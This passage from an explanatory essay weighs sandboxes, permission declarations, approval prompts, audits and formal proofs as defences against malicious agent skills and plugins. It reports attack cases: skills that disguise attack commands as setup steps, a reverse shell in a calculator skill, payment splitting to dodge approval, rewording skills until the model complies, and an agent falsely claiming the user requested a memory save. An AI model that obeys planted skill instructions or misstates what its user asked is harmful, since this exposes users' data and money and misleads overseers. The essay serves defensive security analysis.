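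| Component | Chance that it is malicious | Expected loss with full access | Expected loss when confined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the badge | 0.033% | $16.50 | $0.17 |
| Picked without looking for a badge | 0.33% | $165 | $1.65 |
| Known to have no badge | 0.46% | $230 | $2.30 |

A confined component chosen without checking for a badge has an expected loss of $1.65, a tenth of the $16.50 for a badged component with full access. Even a confined component known to have no badge has an expected loss of only $2.30.

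This assumes, above all, that the confinement holds. Suppose a share q of attacks break out and then cost the full $50,000. The expected loss for the component without a badge becomes:

0.0046 × (500 + 49,500 × q)

This reaches $16.50 when q is about 6%, so if more than about one attack in sixteen can escape, the user would be better off giving full access to the badged component.

The example also covers only deliberate harm. Including honest mistakes would strengthen the case for confinement, because a limit caps the damage whatever the cause, while a badge does little to prevent mistakes. The badge's percentages also might not hold if it unlocked full access, because attackers would have more reason to get it.

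Confining a component takes time to set up. If it didn't, users should confine everything, and origin would hardly matter. Confining the badged component saves about $16 in expected losses, and confining the one without a badge saves about $228. For someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, that justifies spending 16 minutes on the first and almost four hours on the second. The best argument for grading permissions by origin seems to be that it puts the effort where it prevents the most harm.

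### Ways to confine a component

A sandbox, usually enforced by the operating system, limits which files a program can open and whether it can use the network. Without network access, the reverse shell in the math-calculator skill couldn't have reached the attacker, but the skill could still have done arithmetic.

*Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex combines a sandbox, which limits what the agent can do, with rules on when it has to ask permission. An action needs to pass both. If an update to a plugin's network policy fails, Codex blocks network access, which is safer than allowing it.

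Codex applies its sandbox to a whole session, however, so a plugin from the user's employer and one from a stranger have the same permissions if they run in the same session. Vaughan recommends putting them in separate sessions. A user could keep email and customer files in one session and run the stranger's plugin in another, with an empty folder and no network access. Copying results from the second session to the first brings back some of the risk, because the first session's agent then reads text that the stranger's plugin may have influenced.

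Permissions for each component would be more convenient. *SkillGuard* (2026) adapts Android's permission system for apps. A skill declares what it needs, the system turns the declaration into specific permissions, and software checks each action against them. Microsoft's *Agent Marketplace*, a toolkit for managing plugins, also lets plugins include such declarations. Its sample search plugin requests "network:read", and the publisher can sign the file containing the request to protect it from tampering. Other software still has to stop the plugin from doing anything it didn't request.

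It is hard to write a good list of permissions for a skill. *SkillScope* (2026) argues that whether a skill has too much permission depends on the task. An email skill needs permission to send messages when the user wants to reply to someone, but not when the user wants a summary of the inbox. Agents aren't reliable at choosing permissions either. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a test in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included others they didn't.

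Once an agent has read a skill from an unknown source, the skill's instructions can affect how it uses every other tool in that session. If they lead the agent to send an email through the employer's plugin, software that checks only the plugin's permissions will allow it. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking a skill's origin all the way to the final action. A cruder solution is to limit the whole session to what its least trusted component is allowed to do. This is the only option for an adapter, which changes the model itself and so can't be restricted separately from the agent.

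Some actions, such as payments, deletions and sending private data, are serious enough to need a person's approval each time. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to the exact effect of an action. On 97 harmless tasks, the designs required an average of 0.75 approvals per task and every task succeeded, although software stood in for the human approvers. Two attacks got through because the rules didn't require approval. One split a payment into smaller ones, which a limit on the total would have stopped. In the other, the agent falsely claimed that the user had asked it to save something to its memory. The client therefore needs its own record of where a request came from, rather than relying on the agent's account.

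Approval rules can also miss actions they should cover. Wang and colleagues confirmed 104 flaws through which text in a skill could cause harm, such as by making the agent run a command or disclose a file. Eight of the 11 agents had adjustable approval rules, which should have covered 89 of the flaws. With the strictest settings that worked without a person present, 31 of those 89 (35%) were still open, because some actions never went through the approval check and the rules didn't mention others. In the worked example, the advantage would disappear if 6% of attacks escaped confinement. The two percentages measure different things, since one counts known flaws and the other attacks, but anyone who plans to rely on confinement should test it first.

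### Why the limits have to be outside the model

It would be simpler if agents could recognise malicious skills and refuse to follow them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, tested how often agents do this. They took 471 attack commands from a public security-testing library and had language models describe each one as routine setup work, producing 2,826 malicious skill files. They then asked two coding agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, which could act without asking for approval, to build a simple web app in a project containing one of these files.

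Across 5,629 runs, Gemini CLI decided to carry out the harmful step about 96% of the time and Qwen Code 72–74% of the time. The agent explicitly recognised the danger and declined in only 112 runs (1.99%). Most of the other attacks failed by luck, because the agent overlooked the instruction or mentioned it without acting on it.

Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent stated that it would run the command. They found independent evidence that the command had run in only one case, and attributed the low count to a two-minute time limit and a restrictive test environment. They also used a single task, one style of disguise and two models that are no longer among the strongest. Better models would probably detect more of the attacks, as Claude did in some of Island's tests.

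Still, skills are useful because agents follow them, and agents seem to give an installed skill more weight than other text. When Wang and colleagues pasted the text of their malicious skills into an ordinary message, only 33 of the 104 attacks worked. Some of that drop is expected, because they had selected attacks that had already worked once and models don't behave the same way every time. But some of the agents had standing instructions to read and follow a matching skill, which a pasted message doesn't trigger.

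An attacker can keep rewording a skill until the model accepts it. A sandbox without network access blocks connections even if the model accepts the skill, so rewording doesn't get around it. But if the model can change its own limits, an attacker can use a skill to persuade it to do so. *The Agentic Company OS* therefore doesn't let agents edit the levels that control them.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the publisher

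A component could also earn wider permissions through evidence that anyone can check, whoever published it.

Reproducible builds are one source of such evidence. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. To achieve this, developers often have to remove dates and folder names that compilers insert. Several independent people can then build the program and compare their files' hashes with the hash of the publisher's copy. If the hashes match, users no longer have to trust the publisher's build system, where the attack on TanStack took place, but they still need someone to read the source code.

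Reviewing source code takes much less work with AI. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source projects for security flaws, and outside firms assessed most of a set of 1,752 that the model had rated as high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, but knew of repairs for only 629, or about one in eight. Some of the reports were probably recent, so more repairs may follow. Until a flaw is repaired, an audit that finds it gives users a reason to confine the component.

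An audit shifts trust from the publisher to the auditor. That is an improvement if several auditors work independently, or if users can repeat the tests themselves. Kapner suggests in his article for Red Hat that if a publisher promises a plugin never uses the network, the plugin should come with a test that fails if it does. Anyone can run that test on the version they are about to install.

Trust in a machine-checked proof depends even less on who wrote it. The author states a property of a program precisely and writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. It will also reject an invalid proof from a dishonest publisher, so a user who runs the checker can accept a valid proof from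 an anonymous account as readily as one from Google.

Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It covered 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries, and proved that each exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a particular type of processor running Linux, and don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

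Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a proof covers only the property and the model of the computer that its author chose. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point is sound. The postmark-mcp tool server could have been proved never to crash and still have sent a copy of every email to its developer. A proof that it sent messages only to the addresses the user gave would have ruled that out. For agent components, proofs of properties like this one, or "never opens a network connection", would be more useful than a guarantee against crashes, and they could justify wider permissions for components from unknown publishers.

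None of this evidence can show that written instructions are safe. A plain skill has nothing to build, and an auditor who reads its text may still be unable to tell whether it is harmful, as with the sales-email skill and its unknown outside address. Nobody can prove that a skill is harmless, because that would require precisely defining harmless instructions and reliably predicting how a model will respond to them.

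Weights are also hard to verify. Proving that the program that loads an adapter never runs hidden code would not show how the model behaves afterwards. Repeating the training could in principle confirm how the publisher made the adapter, but small differences in the calculations usually produce different weights, and few publishers release all their data. Even an exact repeat would reproduce any backdoor that was in the data. Since no one can fully check a skill or an adapter, limits on what the agent can do have to compensate.

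### Does confinement make components useless?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A skill that books flights needs network access, and one that tidies a photo collection needs access to the photos.

Many components need very little access, though. A calculator needs no files, and a skill for editing documents can work on copies. Strict default limits on these barely inconvenience the user. The flight-booking skill could be limited to one airline's website and have to ask before it pays. The difficult cases are components that need exactly what an attacker would want, such as a skill that manages passwords. No limit can make such a component both useful and harmless, so the user has to rely on origin and inspection, or do without it.

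### Do people tire of approving?

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when Anthropic tested people with disguised dangerous commands, people blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. According to Hyrax's account of the test, the share blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

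Real incidents follow the same pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file problems involving agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing only the command "python3 setup.py".

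People also find refusals less useful than they might expect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, raises the problem that an agent refused one action may find another way to reach the same goal. A sandbox can block those other ways too.

One response is to let software make most of the decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds only one that could provide both few interruptions and high security. That design screens actions by risk and asks the user only about the dangerous ones. In May the paper reported that no product had adopted it. Claude Code's auto mode, the default on most of its plans since August, seems close to this design. A separate model checks each action, and in Anthropic's test it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the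 gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

The worked example shows why screening shouldn't replace a sandbox. Suppose each malicious component without a badge gets one attempt, and the only protection is a guard with one of these success rates. The expected loss is about $199 if the guard is a person clicking through prompts and $25 if it is Anthropic's checker. Both are higher than the $16.50 for a badged component with no protection. Approval works better on top of a sandbox, for the few actions the sandbox can't safely allow. *Approve What, Exactly?* adds that the remaining prompts must be "the ones that matter". According to Hyrax, Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, so people seem to pay attention when a decision is rare and easy to understand.

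### What happens to newcomers?

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes levels from "unsigned" to "formally verified", with new anonymous skills at the bottom. To reach the third level, a skill needs a history of use and community reviews. If companies refuse to install anything below that level, as the proposal allows, a new publisher can't get the users it needs to build that history.

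Graded permissions are easier on newcomers than an admission rule, because people can try an unknown skill in a sandbox at little risk. But newcomers still compete with established publishers whose skills are allowed to do more, and a newcomer's skill may look worse because of its restrictions rather than its quality.

*SoK* would promote a skill after it has behaved reliably many times and demote it after a single violation. This lets honest newcomers earn trust, but patient attackers can earn it the same way. ShadyPanda's browser extensions behaved well for years before they turned malicious. Demoting a skill after a theft also doesn't recover what the attacker stole. *The Agentic Company OS* leaves open how results should change a skill's trust level. Good behaviour inside a sandbox is weak evidence of how a skill will act outside it, since a malicious skill can wait until it leaves the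 sandbox to attack. It would be safer to base promotion on a fresh audit, a test or a proof, and to grant one permission at a time. A skill that had earned access to a calendar would then still need separate permission to access the user's bank account.

### Who gets to grant the labels?

If a component's permissions depend on a label, the company that grants the label gains power over every publisher. It could charge high fees, process competitors' applications slowly or give its own plugins wider permissions than anyone else's. Most large platforms publish their own components, so they would have a motive to do so. If a dominant labeler became careless, it would also be as hard to drop as Symantec was.

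Allowing several labellers reduces this power, but if any one label is enough, attackers will apply to the most careless labeller. Browsers have the same problem with certificate authorities. An agent could require two independent labels before it gives a component access to money or passwords, and accept one for anything less. That would make a single careless or dishonest labeller less dangerous, but small publishers would have to pay for two sets of checks.

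Users and employers can also keep the final decision. A label could count as evidence for raising the suggested limit, while the user's settings determine the maximum. Tests and proofs that anyone can rerun further reduce labellers' influence, because a publisher who was refused a label could still show that a program never uses the network. Such evidence is scarce for skills and adapters, so labellers would keep most of their influence there.
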